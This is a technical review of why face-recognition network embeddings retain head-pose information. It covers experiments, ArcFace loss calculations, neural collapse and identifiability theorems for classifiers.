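A smaller experiment on facial expression has the controls that the yaw experiment lacks. Schwartz, O'Nell and colleagues (2023), in *Challenging the Classical View*, trained versions of one convolutional architecture on different tasks. One version learned to identify 1,503 people from CelebA photographs, another to name seven facial expressions, and a third to classify land use in 2,100 images. A fourth kept its random weights. The researchers made ten copies of each version with different starting weights and averaged the results.

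They tested all four on studio photographs of 70 people showing seven expressions from the front and from 45 degrees to either side. They froze each network, fitted a linear classifier to its features from two of the three views, and tested the classifier on the third. Turning the head changes nearly every part of the picture, so a classifier that had only memorised pixel patterns would do badly. The table gives the accuracy in per cent, using features from each network's last block of layers.

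| Features | Identity | Expression |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Guessing | 1.4 | 14.3 |
| Pixels | 6.3 | 20.4 |
| Untrained network | 6.1 | 16.5 |
| Land-use network | 29.6 | 33.0 |
| Expression network | 20.2 | 53.4 |
| Identity network | 53.8 | 44.4 |

The expression network was trained without identity labels, yet its features allowed people to be identified with three times the accuracy of the pixels. Accuracy was 9.6 per cent after the first convolutional layer and 6.3 after the first block, then rose to 14.8 after the second and 20.2 after the third. The untrained network reached 13.6 per cent after its second block before falling to 6.1, so the architecture could account for most of the expression network's accuracy up to the second block.

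But a network trained to classify land images did even better at identification, scoring 29.6 per cent. The expression network's ability to identify faces therefore need not come from a special link between expression and identity. Schwartz and colleagues propose that the tasks are linked because separating expression from identity for one should help separate them for the other. Their identification result is equally consistent with the view that any demanding visual training produces features useful for telling faces apart.

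The reverse case is closer to the question about pose, because expression, like yaw, changes between photographs of one person. A linear classifier trained on the identity network's features recognised expressions with 44.4 per cent accuracy, more than twice the pixel baseline and well above the results for both the untrained network and the land-use network. Accuracy was 23.0 per cent after the second block, and most of the increase came in the last. Identity training therefore made expression readable, although one would have expected it to discard expression, and general visual training explains only part of the effect.

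Yaw may not behave the same way. These networks were small and were trained on fewer than 29,000 grey photographs of 48 by 48 pixels. The identity network identified the right person in only 26.5 per cent of new CelebA images. It may resemble a larger network early in training, before the decline that Dhar and colleagues measured. That decline would be expected if each person's embeddings gradually converge on their mean, a tendency known as neural collapse.

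### Object pose and mirror-image views

The evidence that pose information increases from early to late processing stages is better for object recognition than for face recognition. In macaque monkeys, an object's position, size and pose are easier to read linearly from inferior temporal cortex, a late stage of the brain's object-recognition pathway, than from earlier visual areas. The test used 5,760 images of 64 objects at random positions, sizes and angles against unrelated backgrounds. A convolutional network trained to categorise objects shows the same pattern, and its top hidden layer gives the best readout of every property tested, even though none of these properties affects an object's category.

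Finding an attribute late in a visual system does not always mean that the system built it. Karami, Nigam and colleagues (2026), in *Re-emergence of orientation coding in primate IT cortex and deep networks*, scanned two macaques as they watched striped patterns tilted one way or the other. A linear classifier could tell the tilt from activity in the first visual area with about 66 per cent accuracy in each animal, and from activity at the far end of inferior temporal cortex with about 60 per cent. The first visual area is known to respond strongly to tilt, so the later signal could simply have survived from there. The pose of an object on a cluttered background is much harder to read early on, so finding it later is better evidence that the system built it.

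Training also determines which part of the pose a network keeps. Some neurons in a face-selective region of the macaque brain respond alike to left and right profiles but differently to a frontal view. Farzmahdi, Zarco and colleagues (2024), in *Emergence of brain-like mirror-symmetric viewpoint tuning in convolutional neural networks*, looked for the same pattern in the object-recognition network AlexNet, using computer-generated objects at nine yaw angles from −90 to +90 degrees. For each object and layer, they tabulated how much the responses differed between every pair of views. They then correlated this table with a copy in which each view was swapped with its mirror image. A correlation near 1 means the layer distinguishes views but treats mirror images alike.

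For faces, the index stayed below 0.1 throughout the convolutional layers and jumped above 0.6 at the first fully connected layer. The index remained roughly constant in an untrained AlexNet, so the jump depends on training. VGGFace, a network trained only to identify people, also showed the effect.

The explanation has two steps. Let $g$ be the operation of mirroring an image or a map of responses. Training on symmetric objects pushes the convolutional layers $f$ towards reflection equivariance, which means that mirroring the input mirrors the response map: $f(g(x))=g(f(x))$. A later layer $h$ then pools over the whole map and ignores where each response occurred, so that

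$$h(f(g(x)))=h(g(f(x)))=h(f(x)).$$

The pooled responses are the same for an image and its mirror image. Replacing AlexNet's first fully connected layer with simple averaging gave nearly the same index, which suggests that the index depends much more on the equivariance of the earlier layers than on the weights learned by the fully connected layer.

To find out which part of the training was responsible, Farzmahdi and colleagues trained a smaller network on photographs of house numbers. Most digits are asymmetric, and the network showed little mirror symmetry when tested on faces. They then mirrored half of the training images but kept the labels, so that a 7 and a backwards 7 both counted as a 7. The network now showed the symmetry on faces, although it had never been trained on them. The symmetry disappeared when they used the same images but gave the mirrored digits their own labels, so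 the labels determined whether the network treated left and right alike.

Using a strict criterion for mirror symmetry, Farzmahdi and colleagues found more than twice as many mirror-symmetric units in the first fully connected layer of a trained network as in untrained networks of the same design. Baek and colleagues had earlier found such units in networks with random weights, which seemed to make training unnecessary. Farzmahdi and colleagues reproduced that finding but noticed that many units with lopsided responses also met the original, looser criterion.

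Engineers often train face classifiers on flipped photographs under the same identity label, much as with the mirrored digits. The classifiers' embeddings should therefore preserve how far a head is turned better than which way. If an embedding were perfectly mirror-symmetric, a probe's output would be the same for +30 and −30 degrees, and if both were equally common, its best prediction would be zero. A probe for signed yaw could therefore miss pose information that a probe for absolute yaw would find. Parde and colleagues avoided this problem in their early probe by flipping all left-facing images first. Newer face networks built on transformers may not have this symmetry, because the one vision transformer that Farzmahdi and colleagues tested did not show it.

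## Why does an identity loss leave pose in the embedding?

An identity loss probably leaves pose in the embedding because it has almost no effect on a photograph that the network already classifies with confidence, even if the photograph's embedding is still far from those of the same person's other photographs. The stricter argument that the loss cannot act on pose at all fails for face networks because they have too many classes. It is also plausible that a network needs pose to recognise turned faces, but nobody appears to have tested this directly.

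### Directions without a gradient

Training changes an embedding through the gradient, which lists how fast the loss changes with each of the embedding's numbers. For softmax cross-entropy and a single photograph with embedding $z$, the gradient is

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial z}=W^{\top}(p-y)=\sum_{j}(p_j-y_j)\,W_j.$$

Here $W$ is the output layer's matrix, with one row, or weight vector, per person, $p$ lists the probabilities the classifier assigns, and $y$ is 1 for the correct person and 0 for everyone else. Each training step moves the embedding against the gradient, towards the correct person's weight vector and away from each other person's in proportion to the probability the classifier wrongly gives them.

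The gradient is therefore a weighted sum of the weight vectors. If a direction $v$ is at right angles to all of them, then $Wv=0$ and the gradient has no component along $v$. These directions make up the null space of $W$. Suppose an embedding has three numbers and there are two people, with weight vectors $(1,0,0)$ and $(0,1,0)$. The third number affects neither person's score, so it could encode the yaw exactly without changing the loss.

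The size of the null space depends on the number of classes. An ImageNet classifier such as ResNet-50 has 1,000 classes and a 2,048-number feature. Its 1,000 weight vectors can span at most 1,000 dimensions, so its null space has at least 1,048. Yadid, Levi and colleagues (2026), in *Make it SING*, removed the null-space part of features from such classifiers and confirmed that the class scores hardly changed.

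In face recognition, the training set has far more people than the embedding has dimensions. With 360,000 people and a 512-dimensional embedding, the weight vectors will normally span all 512 dimensions, so the null space contains only zero. Even the 10,548 people used to train the older networks of Parde and colleagues are far more than this requires. Any change in a face embedding, including one caused by a turn of the head, will therefore alter at least one person's score.

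The same argument applies one layer earlier. The ResNet of Dhar and colleagues apparently uses a linear layer to compress 2,048 pooled features into a 512-number embedding. If so, at least 1,536 independent directions at the pooling layer have no effect on the embedding, and pose could remain in them without affecting the loss. This would fit their finding that yaw expressivity halves at that step, but it can't explain the pose that reaches the embedding.

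Even where free directions exist, training changes how well an irrelevant attribute can be read. In *What shapes feature representations?*, Hermann and Lampinen (2020) drew 100,000 images, each with one of ten shapes, ten textures and ten colours. They trained AlexNet and ResNet-50 to classify one of these attributes while the other two varied independently of it, and fitted linear classifiers to the upper layers before and after training. The target attribute became easier to read, unless accuracy was already at the maximum. The other two became harder to read than in the untrained network, though accuracy stayed above the 14.3 per cent expected from guessing.

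Each of these tasks had only seven classes, so the gradient was zero along more than 2,000 directions in the space of ResNet-50's 2,048 pooled features. This did not keep the irrelevant attributes intact, probably because the gradient is zero only at the top layer. Filters in lower layers contribute to many features at once, so a change that improves the encoding of shape can damage the encoding of colour. Hermann and Lampinen also used weight decay, which shrinks every weight slightly at each step and so erodes whatever the loss does not maintain.

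### How close is close enough?

For face networks, the size of the gradient matters more than its direction. Take ArcFace, whose loss for one photograph is

$$L=-\log\frac{e^{s\cos(\theta_y+m)}}{e^{s\cos(\theta_y+m)}+\sum_{j\neq y}e^{s\cos\theta_j}},$$

where $\theta_j$ is the angle between the embedding and person $j$'s weight vector, and $y$ is the correct person. Deng and colleagues scale every weight vector to length one, so that it serves as a kind of centre for that person's embeddings, and rescale every embedding to length $s$. The margin $m$ makes training harder by treating the photograph as if it were further from the correct centre than it is. They set $s=64$ and $m=0.5$ radians, or about 29 degrees.

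The following calculation, which is original to this report, estimates how far a photograph can be from its centre before this loss becomes noticeable. It assumes 360,000 people, about four times as many as in the largest training set Deng and colleagues list, with centres spread at random in 512 dimensions.

If the cosine between an embedding and its correct centre is 0.8, the angle between them is 36.9 degrees, or 0.644 radians. Adding the margin increases the angle to 1.144 radians and reduces its cosine to 0.414, so the correct person's score is $64\times0.414\approx26.5$. The cosines with the other centres average zero, with a standard deviation of $1/\sqrt{512}\approx0.044$. For a bell curve of that width, the average of $e^{64\cos\theta_j}$ is about $e^{64^2/(2\times512)}=e^{4}\approx55$. The sum over 360,000 people is roughly 20 million, or $e^{16.8}$, so the loss is about $e^{16.8-26.5}\approx0.00006$.

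The same calculation for other angles gives these values:

| Angle from the correct centre | Loss |
| --- | --- |
| 30° | 0.00000007 |
| 36.9° | 0.00006 |
| 40° | 0.0015 |
| 45° | 0.26 |
| 50° | 4.2 |
| 60° | 15 |

The loss is close to zero up to about 40 degrees from the centre and then climbs steeply. The pull towards the centre is about 4,000 times stronger at 45 degrees than at 36.9. The correct person's softmax probability, margin included, falls to one half at about 46 degrees. Reducing the number of people from 360,000 to 10,000 would move that point only to 49 degrees, while removing the margin would move it to 75.

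An angle of 36.9 degrees leaves a lot of room. If $c$ is the centre and the embedding has length one, then

$$z=0.8\,c+0.6\,u,$$

where $u$ is a unit vector at right angles to $c$. So 36 per cent of the embedding's squared length can depend on something other than identity at almost no cost. If a left profile were displaced along $u$ and a right profile along $-u$, the cosine between the two embeddings would be only $0.64-0.36=0.28$. Both photographs would have a negligible training loss, yet a system that compared them directly might well conclude that they showed different people.

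Trained networks appear to leave room of this size. On the training photographs from CASIA-WebFace, Deng and colleagues measured a mean angle of 38.45 degrees between an embedding and the mean embedding of the same person. The example instead uses the angle to the person's weight vector, which was about 14 degrees from the mean embedding. With the same normalised loss but no margin, the mean angle was 50.50 degrees, so the margin tightened the clusters, as we would expect from the calculation. Deng and colleagues also found that differences in pose and age considerably widened the angle between matching photographs.

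Pulling each person's photographs closer together in the embedding brings no obvious further benefit. Deng and colleagues added a loss term that penalises the angle between an embedding and its centre. With a loss that had no margin, the term cut the mean angle from 50.50 to 17.50 degrees, but it also brought different people closer together, reducing the mean angle between one person's mean embedding and the nearest other person's from 59 to 24 degrees. With ArcFace, accuracy on a test that matches frontal photographs with profiles was slightly lower with the term than without it, at 95.37 per cent compared with 95.56. If the remaining variation did much harm to recognition across poses, reducing it should have helped on this test.

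The loss allows more variation in some directions than in others. In the example, the displacement $u$ has no particular relation to the other centres. If it pointed at someone else's centre, the loss would jump, because the embedding would resemble that person's. Pose can therefore vary without raising the loss much only along directions that don't lead towards other people's centres.

A network trained on animals and plants shows a similar arrangement. *BioCLIP 2* (Gu, Stevens and colleagues, 2025) trained an image network on 214 million images of organisms from about 952,000 taxonomic groups. The labels did not mention sex or life stage, but within a species, the embeddings of males and females, or of young and adults, remained distinct. The differences between these groups lay roughly at right angles to the differences between species, and the groups became easier to separate as the training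 set grew.

To explain this, Gu and colleagues also prove that once the species are well separated, their loss depends mainly on keeping the variation within a species at right angles to the differences between species, and much less on how large that variation is. The proof doesn't carry over directly to a softmax over people, because their loss was contrastive and matched images with text describing their place in the taxonomy. But the geometry is much the same as in the ArcFace example.

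The simplest explanation for why pose in particular fills the available room is that the photograph already contains it, and a network passes some of it on unless training removes it. Removing pose lowers the loss until the photograph is safely classified, but hardly at all after that. This fits Dhar and colleagues' finding that yaw expressivity declines during training, mostly in the first half.

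### Does the network need pose to recognise a turned face?

Pose could also be useful to the network for telling people apart. Suppose the distance between one person's eyes equals the distance from their eyes to their mouth. At a yaw of 30 degrees, the eyes appear closer together by a factor of about $\cos 30^\circ\approx0.87$, while the distance to the mouth stays nearly the same. Someone whose true ratio is 0.87 shows the same ratio when seen from the front. To tell the two people apart by this ratio, a network has to take the yaw into account.

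A network might recognize a person from different angles by estimating yaw and correcting for it. Or it might have separate detectors for the frontal and profile views of the same feature, and the pattern of active detectors would then reveal the pose. But it could also rely on cues that look much the same from any angle, such as a scar or tinted glasses, in which case it would not need pose.

Some earlier results fit the idea that pose is useful. Yaw expressivity rose early in training in Dhar and colleagues' networks, identity training made facial expression easier to read, and pose became more expressive with depth in the body-recognition networks that had to match infrared images. These results show that an attribute became more available, but they don't show that the network used it to identify anyone.

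Hermann and Lampinen's experiments seem to suggest the opposite, since only the attribute that the network had to classify became easier to decode. However, their attributes did not interfere with one another as pose and identity do. For example, a network can recognise a triangle without working out its colour. Rotation would be a closer parallel to pose. They turned each shape by up to 45 degrees either way, but they fitted classifiers only for shape, texture and colour, so we don't know whether the networks came to encode the angle.

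A second experiment in the same paper bears on what we can infer from finding pose in a network. Hermann and Lampinen trained a small network on strings of 32 binary digits, in which one half contained an easy feature and the other half a difficult one. A single linear layer could compute the easy feature but not the difficult one, a parity rule that depends on whether the number of ones is odd or even. After training, a linear classifier could read the easy feature fairly well even when that feature had no bearing on the label, but it could read the difficult feature reliably only when separate tests showed that the network was relying on it.

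Pose seems to be more like the easy feature than the difficult one, so finding it in a network is weaker evidence that the network uses it. Dhar and colleagues found that yaw expressivity was already high in the grey pixel values, so its presence later in the network needs no explanation. Yaw also seems to be learned early, which may help it to persist. *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more* (2024), which extends this work with similar coloured shapes, lists learning order among the things that bias a network's representations.

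Even if a network needs pose to recognise faces, that would better explain why pose is present in the middle layers than why it remains in the embedding, since the angle is no longer useful once the network has corrected for yaw. This matches the decline in pose information that Dhar and colleagues found after the late convolutional layers. A direct test would remove yaw information from one of those layers and check whether the network became worse at recognising turned faces but not frontal ones.

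### Incomplete collapse

The calculation for ArcFace shows that the loss becomes very small well before an embedding reaches its centre, but it never becomes exactly zero. With enough training, even a weak pull might bring all of a person's photographs together. Researchers have observed this tendency, neural collapse, in many classifiers. Wu and Papyan (2024), in *Linguistic Collapse*, describe four changes that occur late in training:

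- The embeddings of each class converge on their class mean.
- The class means become equally long and equally far apart, measured from their common average.
- The weight vectors of the output layer line up with the class means.
- The classifier ends up choosing whichever class has the nearest mean.

Convergence on the mean is the change that matters for pose. A common measure of it is

$$\mathrm{NC}_1=\frac{1}{n}\,\mathrm{Tr}\!\left(\Sigma_W\Sigma_B^{\dagger}\right),$$

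where $n$ is the number of classes, $\Sigma_W$ the average covariance of embeddings around their own class mean, and $\Sigma_B$ the covariance of the class means around the overall mean. The symbol $\dagger$ stands for a pseudo-inverse, a form of matrix inverse that also exists when the class means do not span every dimension. The measure compares within-identity variation with the differences between people, and it is zero when collapse is complete. All photographs of a person in the training set would then have the same embedding, and no probe could tell a profile from a frontal view.

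Wu and Papyan list four conditions for expecting collapse. The number of classes should be at most one more than the number of dimensions, the classes should be equally large, the labels should be correct, and training should continue well after the network stops making errors on its training images. Face networks fail the first condition, since an embedding of 512 numbers allows for only 513 people. They probably fail others too, because large face collections contain wrong labels and training is fairly short. The batch size and number of steps that Deng and colleagues give imply about 16 passes through their 5.8 million photographs.

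With too many classes, the class means cannot form a perfectly regular arrangement, but the embeddings of each class can still contract. Wu and Papyan trained language models to choose the next word or word fragment from 29,233 possibilities, with embeddings of at most 1,024 numbers. The variation within each class still shrank as the models became larger and were trained for longer. Face networks should therefore move towards collapse without reaching it. The mean angle of 38 degrees that Deng and colleagues measured on their training photographs is direct evidence that ArcFace stops well short of collapse.

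Other recent experiments suggest that ordinary training often ends before collapse. In *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining* (2025), a ResNet-50 trained on CelebA showed no clear collapse within the usual number of steps, and $\mathrm{NC}_1$ had not approached zero even after more than three times as many. That network was trained on images of faces, but not to identify people. *The Sign Code* (2026) reports $\mathrm{NC}_1$ values above 1 for most of the small networks it covers, which were trained on house numbers; a value below 0.1 would indicate meaningful collapse.

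Differences within a class can survive even when this measure indicates collapse. In *Are Neurons Actually Collapsed?*, Yang, Steinhardt and Hu (2023) merged the ten classes of CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs, into five pairs, such as aeroplanes with dogs and cats with ships, and trained a ResNet-18 using only the merged labels. The embeddings formed five tight clusters, as expected under neural collapse, but each cluster consisted of two smaller ones that matched the original classes.

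To check how much of the original information remained, Yang and colleagues reduced the embeddings to two dimensions with t-SNE, a method that tries to keep neighbouring points together. They then used a standard clustering algorithm to split each of the five groups in two. This gave them ten new labels without using the original ones, and they fitted a linear classifier to the embeddings with these labels. It classified new test images into the original ten classes with over 93 per cent accuracy, about as well as a ResNet-18 trained on all ten labels from the start. (They needed the true labels only to work out which cluster corresponded to which class.)

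The order of events resembles what happened to yaw in the face networks. The ten original classes appeared in the embeddings early in training, and the five merged labels became dominant later. Some of the finer structure was still visible after 1,000 passes through the training set. In a companion experiment, Yang and colleagues randomly split each class in two, giving 20 labels. The embeddings again formed ten groups at first, and traces of those groups remained at the end of training.

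There are two reasons to be careful about applying this to pose. First, the result depended on the network's design. Yang and colleagues saw the finer structure in ResNet and DenseNet but not in VGG, an older convolutional network. Second, it depended on how different the merged classes were. When Yang and colleagues trained on CIFAR-100's 20 official groups of related classes, bicycles became mixed up with motorcycles and crabs with lobsters, while buses stayed separate from bicycles. A frontal view and a full profile of one person look very different, but views at 10 and 20 degrees do not, so coarse differences in pose may survive better than fine ones.

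Partial collapse could also make yaw harder to read without destroying much of the information. If each person's embeddings shrink towards their mean but keep their arrangement, larger weights can compensate in a probe fitted to that person alone. They don't work as easily in a probe fitted to everyone, because they also amplify the differences between people, which haven't shrunk along with the differences between views.

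For example, suppose that yaw and identity contribute equal variance along some direction. A probe that reads only this direction would explain half the variance in yaw across people. If the variation due to yaw shrinks to a tenth of its size, its variance falls to a hundredth and the probe explains only about 1 per cent. Within each person's embeddings, yaw would still be as easy to read as before, provided there is little other noise. Parde, Dhar and their colleagues fitted their yaw probes to many people at once, so the errors they report may understate how much pose information remains in each person's embeddings.

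## Does theory predict that a classifier recovers hidden factors such as pose?

Theory predicts that a classifier recovers the hidden factors that help distinguish its classes. Pose isn't one of them if it is unrelated to identity. If the face network's output layer also responds to every direction in the embedding, the theory implies that perfect training would remove pose from the embedding. The theorems therefore better explain why a trait such as sex is easy to read from an embedding than why yaw is.

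### What it means to recover a hidden factor

Suppose a list of hidden numbers $z$ determines each photograph. Some of these numbers describe the person's features, and others describe pose and lighting. A fixed process $g$ turns them into an image, $x=g(z)$. The network $f$ receives only the image and, during training, an identity label. The map from hidden numbers to embedding is $h(z)=f(g(z))$.

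An identifiability theorem shows that training must give $h$ a simple form, so that the hidden numbers can be recovered from the embedding up to a stated ambiguity. In the theorems below, $h(z)=Mz$ for some invertible matrix $M$, so the ambiguity is linear. A linear probe could then read every hidden number perfectly, because each one is a weighted sum of the embedding's coordinates.

These proofs assume that two different settings of $z$ never produce the same photograph. This is only roughly true of faces, since two faces that differ just by a mole on the left cheek look the same in right profile.

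### A theorem for ordinary classifiers

Reizinger, Bizeul and colleagues (2024), in *Cross-Entropy Is All You Need to Invert the Data Generating Process*, prove a result of this kind for classifiers trained with softmax cross-entropy. They treat $z$ as a point on a sphere in $d$ dimensions. Each class $c$ has a centre $v_c$ on the sphere, and its examples scatter around that centre with density

$$p(z\mid c)\propto e^{\kappa v_c^{\top}z}.$$

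This is the von Mises–Fisher distribution, roughly a bell curve wrapped onto a sphere, and a larger $\kappa$ means a tighter cluster. The classes must be equally common, and the differences between their centres must span all $d$ dimensions, which takes at least $d+1$ classes. Under these assumptions, $h$ is linear if the embedding consists of $d$ numbers and training reaches the lowest possible loss.

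The proof starts from the fact that cross-entropy is lowest when the classifier's probabilities equal the true ones. For equally common classes, Bayes' rule makes the true odds between two classes the ratio of their densities. Setting the classifier's log odds equal to the true log odds for classes $c$ and $k$ gives

$$(W_c-W_k)^{\top}h(z)=\kappa\,(v_c-v_k)^{\top}z,$$

where $W_c$ is the output layer's weight vector for class $c$. Every pair of classes supplies one such equation, and the right-hand side is always linear in $z$. Because the differences $v_c-v_k$ span all $d$ dimensions, the equations together determine the whole of $z$ from $h(z)$ by a linear map. So however complicated $g$ is, $f$ must undo it up to a linear map.

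The theorem assumes diverse centres, and this assumption fails if one coordinate of $z$ is pose and everyone has the same distribution of poses. All the centres then have the same pose coordinate, so every difference $v_c-v_k$ is zero there. The differences therefore don't span the space, and the theorem doesn't apply. Reizinger and colleagues conclude that almost any classification task is enough to recover the hidden variables, but a task whose classes all share the same distribution of poses is one of the exceptions.

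The first test of the theorem used simulated data that met its assumptions. A random invertible network served as $g$, and the test measured how much of the variance in $z$ a linear map from the learned embedding could explain.

| Hidden dimensions | Classes | $\kappa$ | Variance explained (%) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 5 | 100 | 10 | 99.8 |
| 10 | 100 | 10 | 97.2 |
| 20 | 100 | 10 | 82.1 |
| 5 | 10 | 10 | 97.5 |
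| 5 | 10,000 | 10 | 99.8 |
| 5 | 100 | 50 | 65.5 |

Recovery was nearly perfect in the easy cases. It still worked when some of the assumptions were violated, reaching 99.6 per cent for normally distributed hidden variables and 85.4 per cent for a more sharply peaked distribution.

The two weakest results are the most relevant to faces, which surely have more than 20 hidden dimensions and form well-separated clusters, with far less overlap between people than between the simulated classes. At $\kappa=10$ in five dimensions, a typical example lies about 36 degrees from its class's centre, and the nearest of the 99 other centres is usually less than 30 degrees from that centre. The classes therefore overlap heavily, and the loss depends on the exact odds between them. At $\kappa=50$ the typical angle is only 16 degrees, so the classes overlap less and more examples have a probability close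 to one for the correct class. Errors in the odds then add little to the loss. This may be why recovery fell to 65.5 per cent, although Reizinger and colleagues attribute a similar drop in their self-supervised runs to samples crowding around their centres.

### Pose in the image experiments

Reizinger and colleagues also trained networks to name the category of objects in standard collections of images with known hidden factors. They then predicted the other factors from the embeddings. These are the correlations between true and predicted viewing angles:

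| Collection and angle | Pixels | Fully connected network | Convolutional network |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Shapes 3D, azimuth | 0.04 | 0.85 | 0.93 |
| Cars 3D, elevation | 0.15 | 0.87 | 0.78 |
| smallNORB, elevation | 0.15 | 0.83 | 0.79 |

Azimuth is the horizontal viewing angle, similar to yaw, and elevation is the vertical one, similar to pitch. Both were almost impossible to decode linearly from the pixels, but fairly easy to decode from the features of a classifier trained only on category labels.

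The theorem doesn't account for these results, however. smallNORB shows toys from five categories, each photographed from the same set of elevations, so elevation gives no information about category. Five centres can also differ in at most four dimensions, too few to cover all the ways the photographs vary. The experiment is still good evidence that pose can become readable without pose labels, but it lacks an untrained network for comparison, so the architecture may explain part of the result.

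An experiment on real photographs did include that control. Researchers used two networks trained on ImageNet to predict 17 yes-or-no properties that human annotators had marked. Most could be predicted better than chance, but some, such as whether a picture was unusually dark or bright, could also be predicted from the pixels or from an untrained network.

Reizinger and colleagues left out factors that wrap around, such as orientation, which returns to its starting point after a full turn, because a network may encode these along a curve. They also acknowledge that an object's pose belongs to the set of three-dimensional rotations, which has a different shape from the sphere in their theorem. This is less of a problem for faces, because yaw from one profile to the other is less than a full turn.

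### Only what affects the label

Zhou and Klindt (2026), in *Complete or Sparse*, prove a more general theorem that also covers hidden variables with no bearing on the label. They assume that the true class probabilities are a softmax of linear scores,

$$p(y\mid z)=\mathrm{softmax}(W^{*}z).$$

The matrix $W^{*}$ describes the data, not the network. After subtracting its average row, its rank $n'$ is the number of independent directions in $z$ that affect the class probabilities. If the embedding has at least $n'$ numbers, every solution with the lowest possible loss has the form

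$$h(z)=Az+\nu(z),\qquad UA=W^{*},\qquad U\nu(z)=0,$$

where $U$ is the network's output layer. The linear part $Az$ contains everything about $z$ that affects the class probabilities and nothing else. The remainder $\nu(z)$ lies in the null space of the output layer, where it can be any function of $z$, or zero.

When the embedding has fewer than $n'$ dimensions, the best encoder is generally nonlinear. In a simulation with $n'=8$ and 64 classes, a nonlinear encoder beat a linear one at two, four and six dimensions, and both were nearly perfect at eight and ten. Nobody knows how many independent directions distinguish hundreds of thousands of faces, so it is unclear whether the embeddings of face networks have fewer than $n'$ dimensions.

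A small example shows what the theorem implies for pose. Let each photograph have two hidden numbers, face width $s$, which varies a little with expression and weight, and yaw $p$. Person $c$'s photographs scatter around average values $a_c$ and $b_c$ in bell curves with a spread of one. The log odds between persons $c$ and $k$ are then

$$(a_c-a_k)\,s+(b_c-b_k)\,p+\text{constant}.$$

If everyone has the same average yaw, the yaw term vanishes and only face width affects the class probabilities. The theorem guarantees that the embedding encodes width linearly. In the null space, the embedding could encode yaw, the cube of yaw or nothing about yaw, and the loss would be the same.

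Now suppose that Anna's averages are $(0,0)$, Ben's are $(2,0)$ because his face is wider, and Carla's are $(0,2)$ because photographers usually catch her with her head turned. The log odds of Ben against Anna are $2s-2$, and those of Carla against Anna are $2p-2$. To get both right, the embedding has to supply width and yaw, each in linear form. (The output layer's offsets take care of the constants.)

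People in real collections differ in how they are usually photographed, so the second case is plausible. But adding mirror images to the training set makes everyone's average yaw zero. People can still differ in how widely their yaw varies, in which case the log odds contain $p^2$ instead of $p$, and the classifier would benefit from information about how far a head is turned, but not about which way. The benefit is probably small in either case, because a person's features are usually enough to identify them. One could test this explanation by training a network on photographs in which everyone has the same distribution of yaw. If yaw were just as readable from that network, differences in how people are photographed could not be the reason.

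The guarantee suits lasting traits better, since these differ between people by definition. The survey by Terhörst and colleagues supports this only in part, because their probe predicted sex very well but face shape much less well. The face shape labels may be unreliable, or face networks may not meet the theorem's conditions.

### A perfect face network would discard pose

The remainder $\nu(z)$ normally can't explain why face embeddings contain pose. In a face network, $U$ normally has no null space beyond zero, so the condition $U\nu(z)=0$ forces $\nu(z)$ to be zero. The embedding is then $h(z)=Az$, which contains no pose if pose doesn't affect the class probabilities.

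But real face embeddings do encode pose, so at least one of the theorem's conditions must fail. The condition most likely to fail is that training reaches the lowest possible loss, because the loss becomes almost flat long before a person's embeddings have converged. Zhou and Klindt also assume an ordinary softmax, and margin losses such as ArcFace's change the solution.

Some theorems about losses that compare pairs of images also suggest that training can remove pose from a representation. *Self-Supervised Learning with Data Augmentations Provably Isolates Content from Style* (2021) divides the hidden variables into content, which two views of a scene share, and style, which can change between them. It gives conditions under which the learned representation contains all the information about content and none about style. If the two views are photographs of one person, identity is content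 and pose is style.

In simulations, *Identifiability Results for Multimodal Contrastive Learning* (2023) found that the representation predicted content almost perfectly, but predicted style at close to chance level unless the style depended on content. Style that did depend on content was partly predictable. Such style corresponds to pose that differs from person to person, as in Carla's case.

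Recognition accuracy can't show whether an embedding contains pose. Sevetlidis (2026), in *A Fiber Criterion for Representation Identifiability in Supervised Learning*, points out that adding an extra quantity to any network's representation changes none of its predictions if the output layer ignores that quantity. The quantity could be yaw. Sevetlidis also trained image classifiers under different constraints and found that they could reach similar accuracy with different representations. Establishing whether an embedding contains pose therefore requires measuring the embedding itself.

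### Why recovery doesn't give one axis per factor

Even where the guarantee holds, it doesn't give yaw a unit of its own. Multiply every embedding by an invertible matrix $M$ and adjust the output layer to compensate, and the class scores stay the same:

$$(WM^{-1})(Mf(x))=Wf(x).$$

Both networks have the same loss. For example, one unit might contain $s+p$ and another $s-p$, where $s$ is face width and $p$ is yaw. Neither unit equals yaw, but half their difference does. A researcher with yaw labels can find that combination with a linear probe, but without labels would see two units that each respond to both width and yaw.

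*Who Guards the Guardians?* (2026) distinguishes this kind of recovery, in which each factor is spread over several coordinates, from a stricter kind, in which each coordinate is a rescaled copy of one factor. Parde, Hill and colleagues found that accurate yaw prediction needed nearly half of an embedding's units, as one would expect from the first kind.

*Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (Locatello, Bauer and colleagues, 2018) proves that, in general, the right axes can't be found from the statistics of unlabeled images. Suppose that yaw and brightness vary independently, each following a bell curve with a standard deviation of one. Their sum and their difference, each divided by $\sqrt2$, have the same properties. Any process that builds photographs from yaw and brightness therefore has a counterpart that builds the same collection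 of photographs from the two mixtures, so no method can determine from the photographs alone which pair was used. *DSReg* (2026) makes the same point about rotations of normally distributed variables, and concludes that the signal that fixes the axes has to come from outside their distribution.

The theorem by Locatello and colleagues applies to any set of two or more independent hidden variables with a probability density, not just those that follow bell curves. They show that all the variables can be mixed together in infinitely many ways without changing their joint distribution.

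They also trained more than 12,000 models on seven image datasets, using six methods designed to give each factor its own coordinate. The random seed and the settings mattered more than the method, and they found no reliable way to pick out the good models without labels for the true factors.

*A Sober Look at the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2020), a later version of the paper, notes that the impossibility proof covers only independent hidden variables, but says a similar result should hold for dependent ones. *A Commentary on the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2020) says that the theorem does not account for structure in how real images arise, and that this structure may lead some models to recover the true factors. They can do so only if the assumptions built into the method happen to suit the data.

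A face classifier also has identity labels, which these methods lack. Under the theorems for classifiers, the labels rule out nonlinear mixing of the factors they cover, leaving only a linear mixture, which is easier to separate. Linear independent component analysis can do this if the factors are independent and don't follow bell curves.

Under other assumptions, training can fix the axes. Zhou and Klindt prove that each unit contains exactly one hidden variable if, among other conditions, all hidden variables and units are non-negative, there are as many units as variables, and training favours small activations. In their simulations, the average correlation between a unit and its matching variable was 0.994. They also show that hidden variables can be recovered from a mixture if only a few are active at once, which is the idea behind sparse autoencoders.

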